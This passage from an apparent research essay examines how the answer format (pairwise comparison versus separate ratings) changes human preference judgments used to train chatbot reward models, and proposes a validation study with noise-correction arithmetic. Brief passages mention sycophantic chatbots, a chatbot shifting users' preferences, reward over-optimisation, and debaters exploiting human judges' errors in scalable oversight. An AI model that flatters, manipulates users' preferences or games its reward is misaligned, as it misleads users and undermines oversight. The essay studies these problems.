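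But no two contexts are exactly alike, so someone must decide which similarities matter. The tenant sees one answer at a time, like the people who voted on A alone, but she has money at stake and will act on what she reads. The essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives an example of how a rule can overlook the feature that matters. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. A developer who sorted situations into parties and other events would treat the bachelorette party like any other party, and however finely she sorted them, she could miss another feature that matters.

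An experiment can show which features of a context change people's judgments, but not which of those changes a chatbot should follow. A developer would correct for the day of the week if ratings were higher on Fridays, but she would give ten-year-olds simpler explanations if they preferred them more than adults did. She treats these two effects of context differently because she has a view about what the answers are for. A reward model that takes the context as an input can apply such distinctions once she has made them. She could avoid making these distinctions by treating every occasion as a separate context, but then no preference learned on one occasion would transfer to another.

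The view also conflicts with what most tenants would say about the deposit example. If the tenant follows A and misses the deadline, the view implies that she still got the right answer, because her screen showed only one answer.

### Better and worse ways to build a preference

If people construct preferences when asked for them, some ways of constructing them may deserve more authority than others. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code" that would identify faults that can arise in the process and set out guidelines to reduce them. Such a code could let us find fault with how a preference was constructed without a pre-existing preference to compare it with, just as an inspector can find a house unsafe without comparing it with an original.

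Gregory and colleagues explain why the process matters so much. Economists can check a survey's estimate of what people would pay for a camera against the market price, but clean air has no market price, and neither does a chatbot's explanation of tenancy law. Gregory and colleagues therefore list five criteria that a survey's procedure should meet, and defend the survey's results by whether the procedure meets them.

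They describe an experiment in which participants judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet the multiples were almost the same. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as the standard, and the second group judged it to be 0.89 times as serious, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages had a correlation of .94. People apparently had firm views about which deaths were more serious but no dollar values to report in such a survey.

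One of Gregory and colleagues' criteria is that a survey should reflect the many qualities people care about. When people make a single overall judgment of something complex, they tend to use only a few of its features, fewer than they say they use. Survey designers should therefore find out in advance which qualities matter to people, then help them weigh those qualities against one another. Another criterion is that a survey should avoid questions people won't answer. In one study, 35% of people either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said they would pay nothing, although their answers on other scales showed they valued it highly.

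*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an early attempt to apply the building code with two managers of oyster habitats. The aim was to reduce the prominence effect, people's tendency to give the most important attribute extra weight when they choose. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. With only two participants, the study shows that the method is workable but doesn't establish that it is reliable.

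In the deposit example, the developer could tell a group of users about the deadline and which exceptions apply to the tenant, give them time to think, and then collect both separate votes and comparisons. If they favoured B in both formats, there would be a strong case for B, because their informed judgment would no longer depend on the format. But if the original users had chosen B only because its long list looked thorough, the informed group might favour A in both. This approach can support either answer, depending on whether users had a good reason for switching.

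The strongest objection is that the designer's choices affect the result. A checklist helps B if it includes an item for deadlines, or A if it includes one for reassurance. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people give extra weight to an otherwise minor attribute when the descriptions cover it for every option but omit other attributes for some options. A designer can therefore change the weights just by choosing which attributes to describe for every option.

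Their criterion of excluding irrelevant considerations gives the designer even more influence. They suspect that people would pay different amounts to restore a damaged habitat depending on whether nature or a careless chemical company caused the damage. The law treats blame as irrelevant to the habitat's value, so a survey for a court should exclude it, but a survey meant to predict a public vote should include it. Payne and colleagues similarly hold that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A developer who wants to predict thumbs-up votes should leave the effect of flattery in her data. If she wants to decide how a chatbot should behave, she may have good reason to remove it, but she would then be deciding part of the result herself.

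This objection also applies to ordinary rating screens. Someone designed the thumbs-up button too, and it favours whatever users notice on a quick reading. A written code at least lets other people see the designer's choices and dispute them, though it can't guarantee that two careful designers will get the same result.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, however carefully people construct them. In their model, people evaluate options against several values, such as honesty and helpfulness, weigh those evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on the context and can leave some options unranked. Someone who records only the final choice doesn't learn the reasons behind it, and so has little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in a new situation.

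They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Human judgments are then evidence of whether an answer meets a standard. They argue that RLHF already works like this in practice, because developers ask contractors whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, not which answers the contractors would want for themselves.

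A good adviser would tell the tenant about the deadline whatever the votes showed, and would leave out exceptions that don't apply to her. By this standard, the chatbot should write a third answer, with A's clarity and B's deadline. The votes are still useful, since A's 88% suggests that users find its style easy to follow. The standard can also explain what was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, even if users' liking for it was stable, because a good assistant doesn't encourage impulsive decisions.

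However, the obvious way to find out what the standards are is to ask people, and their answers may also depend on the format. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Format may matter less for general standards, since almost everyone would agree that an adviser should mention a deadline. But that agreement doesn't settle how much added warmth justifies a longer answer, and the two formats gave different results on this kind of trade-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say definitively what makes a good general-purpose assistant, and leave this for society to decide.

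### Governing how preferences change

All of these approaches could treat people's judgments as something that exists apart from the chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that AI systems help to shape what people want. In their model, the world, a person's preferences and her beliefs all change from one step to the next. The changes depend on what the AI does and on how it presents information or asks for feedback, so the answer format is itself one of the influences on her preferences. They propose that the system should try to improve her well-being over time, within five limits:

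- Inner coherence. The system should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants and her goals, identity or values.
- Reflective endorsement. Looking back at the end of a period, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence. Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a comparison policy, such as minimal intervention.
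- Epistemic integrity. Her factual errors should not grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence shows how such a limit could be set numerically. The developer measures the distance between users' expected preferences under the chatbot and under the comparison policy, then caps both the distance at any one time and the total over the whole period. Suppose that without the chatbot, half of all users would prefer warm answers to complete ones. With it, the share is 52% after one month, 56% after two and 62% after three, so the distances are 2, 6 and 12 percentage points, for a total of 20. If the caps are 10 points at any one time and 25 in total, the chatbot exceeds the first cap in the third month.

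This addresses a risk that the other approaches can miss. If the developer trains on separate votes, the chatbot will learn to write like A. Users may get used to warm answers and start marking down drier ones, so the next round of votes would favour A even more. The votes would then seem to confirm a preference that the chatbot had helped to create. Reflective endorsement would also require the developer to consider what the tenant thinks of the answer after the deadline. Epistemic integrity is weaker than it sounds, however. Unless the missing deadline led users to believe there wasn't one, A would leave their errors as they were, and epistemic integrity would permit it.

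Kanwal and Tran leave the most important decisions open, including the comparison policy, the size of the limits, and which changes count as improvements. They recognise that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because leaving her preferences alone may do harm. They also accept that simpler methods may be adequate for systems with little lasting influence, which might include a chatbot that someone consults once about a deposit.

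Reflective endorsement has a further weakness, because people look back with preferences that the system helped to form. If a chatbot taught its users to care only about warmth, they could approve of that change because of their new preferences. Bounded influence could prevent this, but only if someone sets the limit well and can measure the change. Any measurement depends on the format in which people are asked about their preferences, so a developer who redesigned the rating screen between two surveys could mistake the effect of the new screen for a change in users' preferences.

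## How a cross-context validation study would work

A developer who redesigns her rating screen can measure the effect of the change by having the same people judge the same answers on both screens. She also needs a baseline for how often people contradict themselves when the screen stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with choices but did not measure this baseline, and the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured it only for comparisons. A cross-context validation study would measure both the effect of changing the context and the baseline in the same people.

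### Four judgments of each pair

Suppose the developer has 400 pairs of chatbot answers and recruits 100 people, who each judge 40 pairs. In the comparison format, a person sees both answers and picks one. In the rating format, she sees answers one at a time, with the two answers from each pair spaced well apart, and scores each out of 100. The answer with the higher score counts as her choice, and a coin toss breaks any tie. She judges all her pairs in each of four sessions, held a few days apart, two using comparisons and two using ratings.

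The same people have to do both the comparing and the rating, because otherwise differences between people would look like differences between formats. The developer also has to repeat both formats, because one may be noisier than the other. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, used a similar design for bets, with five sessions, three of them for choices. They concluded that a considerable fraction of preference reversals were pricing errors and that choice errors played a minor role, so retesting only the choices would have missed most of the noise.

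The order of the sessions should be random. If everyone compared first and rated later, the effects of practice or boredom would look like effects of the format. Two comparison sessions and two rating sessions can be ordered in six ways. If the developer uses all six equally often, the average time between two sessions is the same whether or not they share a format.

Equal gaps matter because people can change their minds. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks. A delay makes it harder for people to repeat earlier answers from memory, but also allows real change. If the average gaps are equal, real change should lower agreement within a format and between formats by about the same amount, so it will not look like an effect of the format.

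### Separating the quality from the method

The case for using different methods goes back to Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They described reliability as agreement between two measurements of the same trait using methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements using methods as different as possible. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method.

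One dataset they re-examined, from 1934, shows how strong the method's influence can be. Schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy had a reliability of .82 and correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings were consistent, but they seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy itself.

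To detect this, researchers need to measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in a table, which Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The developer could ask about accuracy and warmth in both formats. Accuracy judged by comparison should agree better with accuracy judged by rating than with warmth judged in either format. If it does not, people may be reporting an overall impression regardless of the question. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

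Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, adds a way to calculate how much each source of variation matters. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives a made-up example in which two raters mark each student's essays on three prompts. He splits the variation in single marks into parts:

- .25 for consistent differences between students.
- .15 for students doing better on some prompts than on others.
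- .04 for raters ranking the students differently.
- .12 for everything else that affects how students rank.

Differences in prompt difficulty and rater strictness don't affect the ranking. Averaging over three prompts and two raters divides the last three parts by 3, 2 and 6, which leaves an error of .09. Consistent differences between students then account for .25/(.25 + .09), or .74, of the variation.

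If the investigator cares only about these three prompts, the share rises to .88, because doing better on one of them now counts as part of what is being measured. The conclusion is narrower, though the data are the same, and Brennan warns that the investigator can no longer infer anything about other prompts.

The judgments in an ordinary preference dataset likewise all share one format, so its reliability figures resemble the .88. By Brennan's arithmetic, an exam with a single prompt could not have a reliability above .25/(.25 + .15), or .63, for prompts in general, even with unlimited raters. If formats mattered as much as his prompts do, a dataset in one format would face the same limit as evidence about other formats, no matter how many comparisons it contained.

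### What existing proposals ask for

Several groups have called for parts of such a study. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks that already require repeated items, so adding a second format would need little more than one more screen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats human error as a problem in its own right. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks whether training works better when developers weight judgments by the rater's confidence, let raters discuss their preferences first, or give them more time to reflect. It also calls for experiments on how small changes affect methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The answer format would be an obvious thing to change. In its questions about rater error, AISI assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know. A crossed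 study can avoid this assumption only because it measures whether judgments are consistent, not whether they are correct.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers debates in which AI systems argue before a human judge. One approach to making these debates safe assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, which researchers should be able to verify by experiment. But even if people are rarely wrong on ordinary questions, they may often be wrong on the questions where trained debaters choose to end the debate. A reward model has a similar problem, because optimisation selects answers that differ from the ones people judged.

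*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, puts "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, asks what human feedback signals measure and notes that researchers have rarely applied what they know about context effects and anchoring to judgments of open-ended text. Both identify the problem, but neither specifies a study that elicits preferences in several formats and repeats each one.

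### Correcting agreement for noise

Two-way choices make the calculation simple. Call the answer that a person would give most often to a pair, in a particular format, her usual answer. Let e be the chance that she gives the other answer on any one occasion. Two of her answers in the same format match if both are usual or both are errors, so her retest agreement, a, is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². If her usual answer is the same in both formats and her errors are independent, the same reasoning gives the cross-format agreement, x:

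2x − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = √((2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1))

Suppose retest agreement is 80% for comparisons and 76% for ratings. The right-hand side is √(.60 × .52), or .56, so x should be about 78%. This noise limit is the agreement to expect if the format doesn't change people's usual answers.

If the observed agreement is only 62%, then 2x − 1 is .24, and dividing by .56 gives a corrected ratio of .43. A ratio of 1 would mean the usual answers always match, and 0 would mean they match half the time, as they would by chance. If the usual answers are opposite on a share d of the judgments, the ratio is 1 − 2d, so d is about 28%.

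| Observed cross-format agreement | Corrected ratio | Usual answers opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 74% | .86 | 7% |
| 70% | .72 | 14% |
| 66% | .57 | 21% |
| 62% | .43 | 28% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Subtracting the expected disagreement (22%) from the observed disagreement (38%) would give 16%, which is too low. When someone's usual answers in the two formats are opposite, an error in one format makes her recorded answers match, so noise hides some real conflicts.

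A person's usual answer may reflect a preference she already had or one she constructs in the same way each time she compares two responses. The calculation can therefore detect a difference between formats, but it can't show whether the preference expressed in either format existed beforehand.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula is a simple "true-and-error" model, one of a family that grew out of the error model Lichtenstein and Slovic tested in 1971. *Individual true and error model* describes the usual version, in which each choice problem can have its own error rate, from 0 to 50%. The calculation above uses one rate per format for all pairs, which is unlikely to be right because people in the three-day retest repeated their strong preferences much more often than their slight ones.

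Error rates that vary from pair to pair don't change the noise limit if the same pairs are hard in both formats to a proportional degree, but they lower it if different pairs are hard in each format. In an extreme case, half the pairs might have 100% retest agreement for comparisons and 52% for ratings, while the other half have 60% for comparisons and 100% for ratings. The averages are still 80% and 76%, but people with the same usual answers in both formats would agree across formats only 66% of the time. A developer who expected 78% would mistake the difference for a format effect.

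The formula can also underestimate the share of pairs whose usual answer differs between formats. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with retest agreement of 95% for comparisons and 91% for ratings, and half are close, with 65% and 61%. If changing the format reversed the usual answer on every close pair but on no clear pair, overall cross-format agreement would be 65%. The formula would estimate that 23% of pairs had opposite answers, when the true share is 50%. The estimate is too low because close pairs, whose answers are mostly noise, count for less in the calculation.

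The best protection is to do the calculation separately for clear and close pairs, or to collect enough repeats to estimate each pair's error rate. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each choice problem four times, enough to fit two error rates per problem. Collecting that many repeats is easier with short descriptions of gambles than with long chatbot answers.

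Memory can also bias the results in either direction. If people copy 30% of their repeated answers from memory within a format, but never across formats, retest figures of 80% and 76% correspond to true rates of about 71% and 66%. The real noise limit is then 68%, and the share of opposite answers is 17% instead of 28%. But if people remember which answer they chose and then rate it higher to be consistent, memory raises cross-format agreement and hides a real difference. Asking people afterwards which pairs they recognised would give a rough check.

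### Training on one format and testing on both

Even if 28% of people's usual answers depend on the format, this might not affect a reward model, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when the votes are pooled. It does affect the model when most of the changes go the same way, for example towards longer answers.

The developer should therefore train two reward models, one on comparisons and one on ratings converted into choices. Both should start from the same network and learn from the same number of judgments of the same training pairs. She then tests each model on the 400 pairs from the crossed study, using people and prompts absent from both models' training data. The table gives invented results for the share of choices each model predicts correctly.

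| | Tested on comparisons | Tested on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 74% | 62% |
| Trained on ratings | 63% | 71% |

The columns are more informative than the rows because both models in a column are tested on the same data. The comparison-trained model falls from 74% to 62% when the test changes from comparisons to ratings, but some of that fall could come from noisier ratings. It leads the ratings-trained model by 11 points on comparisons and trails it by 9 on ratings, so each model has learned something specific to the format it was trained on. If comparisons just carried more information, the comparison-trained model should lead in both columns.

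The developer can also correct these figures for errors in the test data. If a share e of the test choices are errors, and the model's accuracy is unrelated to them, a measured accuracy of A implies that it matches people's usual answers at a rate of

(A − e) / (1 − 2e)

The retest figures imply error rates of 11.3% for comparisons and 13.9% for ratings. At these error rates, the comparison-trained model scores 81% on comparisons and 67% on ratings, while the rating-trained model scores 67% on comparisons and 79% on ratings. Each model predicts the other format much better than chance, so much of what it learned transfers, but it scores 12 to 14 points lower than the model trained on that format.

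Training the same network twice on the same data can also give different results, so the developer should repeat the training several times and check that each model's lead in its own format is larger than the variation between runs. If people's judgments agree across formats as closely as noise allows, but the models still do better in their own formats, the problem is probably in the training, and changing how people judge will not fix it.

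### Comparing the answers each model selects

Two reward models can be similarly accurate on ordinary pairs but differ when a developer optimises against their scores. To check for this, she can generate 64 answers to each of several hundred new prompts. For every prompt, she selects the answer each model scores highest. New judges then assess both selected answers and a randomly chosen one, in both formats and with repeats.

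Suppose the two models' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .5. With best-of-4, the answer that the comparison-trained model picks is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean by its own scores and 0.5 above by the other model's. With best-of-64, the figures are 2.3 and 1.2. Stronger selection raises both scores, but the gap between them grows from 0.5 to about 1.2.

Real scores may behave worse than this at the extremes, as they did for the chatbot trained to win "love" reactions. The developer should therefore test several levels of selection and look for a point where people's judgments of the answers in the other format stop improving or begin to fall. She should also measure retest agreement again on the selected answers, because people may be less consistent about answers chosen as the best of 64 than about ordinary ones. AISI similarly expects people to make more errors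 on the questions that trained debaters seek out.

### Four possible results

If cross-format agreement reaches 77 or 78% when the limit is 78%, and the two reward models do equally well on both tests, the developer can treat the formats as interchangeable and use whichever is cheaper or less noisy. This conclusion applies to similar people judging similar answers, and she would need new evidence before relying on a third format, such as a thumbs-up button.

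The formats might instead agree on the order of the answers but not on their level. Ratings might put 80% of answers above the pass mark, while only 60% win when people compare them with a reference answer that barely deserves to pass. In Brennan's example, the measure of dependability is .74 for ranking students but .68 for judging their level, because a hard prompt or a strict rater lowers everyone's marks without changing the order. If the formats agree only on order, the developer can use the scores for best-of-n or to choose between drafts, but she should not use them with a fixed cut-off. Before using them for reinforcement learning, she should also check the gaps between scores.

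A third possibility is that the formats conflict only on some kinds of pairs. Clear pairs might have a noise limit of 89% and an observed agreement of 87%, which implies opposite answers on 2 or 3% of judgments. Close pairs might have a limit of 64% and an observed agreement of 56%, which implies about 28%. The developer can then safely use the scores to filter out plainly bad answers, but she needs judgments in the target format to choose among good ones. She must sort the pairs beforehand, for example by how strongly a separate group prefers one answer. If she sorted them by how much the formats disagreed, she would find a conflict confined to some pairs even in random data.

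Value-laden pairs need separate treatment because people may answer consistently within each format but give opposite answers across formats, for instance about whether a chatbot should comfort someone or correct them. These conflicting judgments are not noise, and the conflict may persist even among people who care a great deal about the issue. The developer then has to decide which judgment the chatbot should follow, and collecting more judgments in either format won't settle that.

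If the formats conflict on clear pairs as well, she should first check that people understood the rating scale, since a group that read 0 as the best score would produce the same pattern. If they did understand it, she should use each reward model only for the format that supplied its training data. She could also train one model on both formats and tell it which format each judgment came from, or estimate a correction if the difference is regular. Either remedy needs its own test on new pairs. People may still have stable preferences within each format, so the conflict would not show that they have no preferences about the answers.

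### What agreement cannot show

Two formats can share a bias. Someone who always favors the longer answer will do so both when comparing and when rating, and will pass every part of the study. Campbell and Fiske recognised that when two methods are not fully independent, what they share raises all the correlations between them, including those researchers would take as evidence of validity. Comparing and rating are quite similar, since both involve reading text on a screen for a minute or two, often under the same instructions.

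A less similar method would be a better test. For advice about a tenant's deposit, the developer could check whether tenants who followed it got their money back. She could also plant answers with known errors, or ask a team of experts with plenty of time to judge a sample. In the discussion below UK AISI's post, a reader asks how anyone could verify an error rate without knowing the right answers, and the reply is that people with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. Their answers help only if the extra time and expertise remove the bias.

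Some work may be too hard for any group of judges to evaluate reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do AI safety research, and warns that on such tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness". If a proposal contains a flaw that reviewers can't see, they will probably approve it in both formats.

Annotators can also agree perfectly while judging the wrong quality. The four consistency checks would not reveal this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the question and testing whether some items work differently for different groups. Asking about two qualities in both formats would catch some of these cases, but not those in which everyone misreads the question in the same way. Even a correct, unbiased prediction of what people prefer does not settle whether a chatbot should act on it.

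### Cost and smaller designs

The full study requires 16,000 judgments of pairs (100 people × 40 pairs × 4 sessions). At two minutes each and $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, these would cost about $7,500 before platform fees. The reward models need separate training data: 10,000 comparisons and 10,000 ratings of pairs, which would cost about $9,300. A developer who already has comparisons would need only the ratings.

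The developer can halve the cost of the human study by having each person judge each pair only twice. A random quarter of the pairs get two comparisons, a quarter get two ratings, and the rest get one of each, in either order. This is enough because the formula needs only the three agreement rates. With the figures used above, the estimate of 28% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if all the judgments were independent. The actual margin would be somewhat larger because each person supplies many judgments. But nobody judges the same pair twice in each format, so she can't identify which people reliably reverse themselves.

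Very small retests are much less useful. With 75 repeated comparisons, the 68% agreement in the three-day retest has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if the repeats are independent. If a cross-format comparison had the same rating noise and margin of error, 62% agreement would be compatible with no format effect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of comparisons in every round of data collection as a cheap alternative. This could build up a larger sample over time if the instructions and the kinds of answers stay similar.

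One full study can also show where to save money later. In Brennan's example, going from three prompts to six raises the share of consistent variation from .74 to .82, while going from two raters to four raises it only to .78. A developer who found a similar pattern would spend her next budget on more pairs instead of more judges per pair.

AI judges could make a pilot study cheaper still, since they need no delay between sessions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a design in which every model rates every response with every prompt, several times each. The design could also vary answer format. The pilot would show which formats and pairs are worth testing on people, but its noise limit would apply only to the AI judges.
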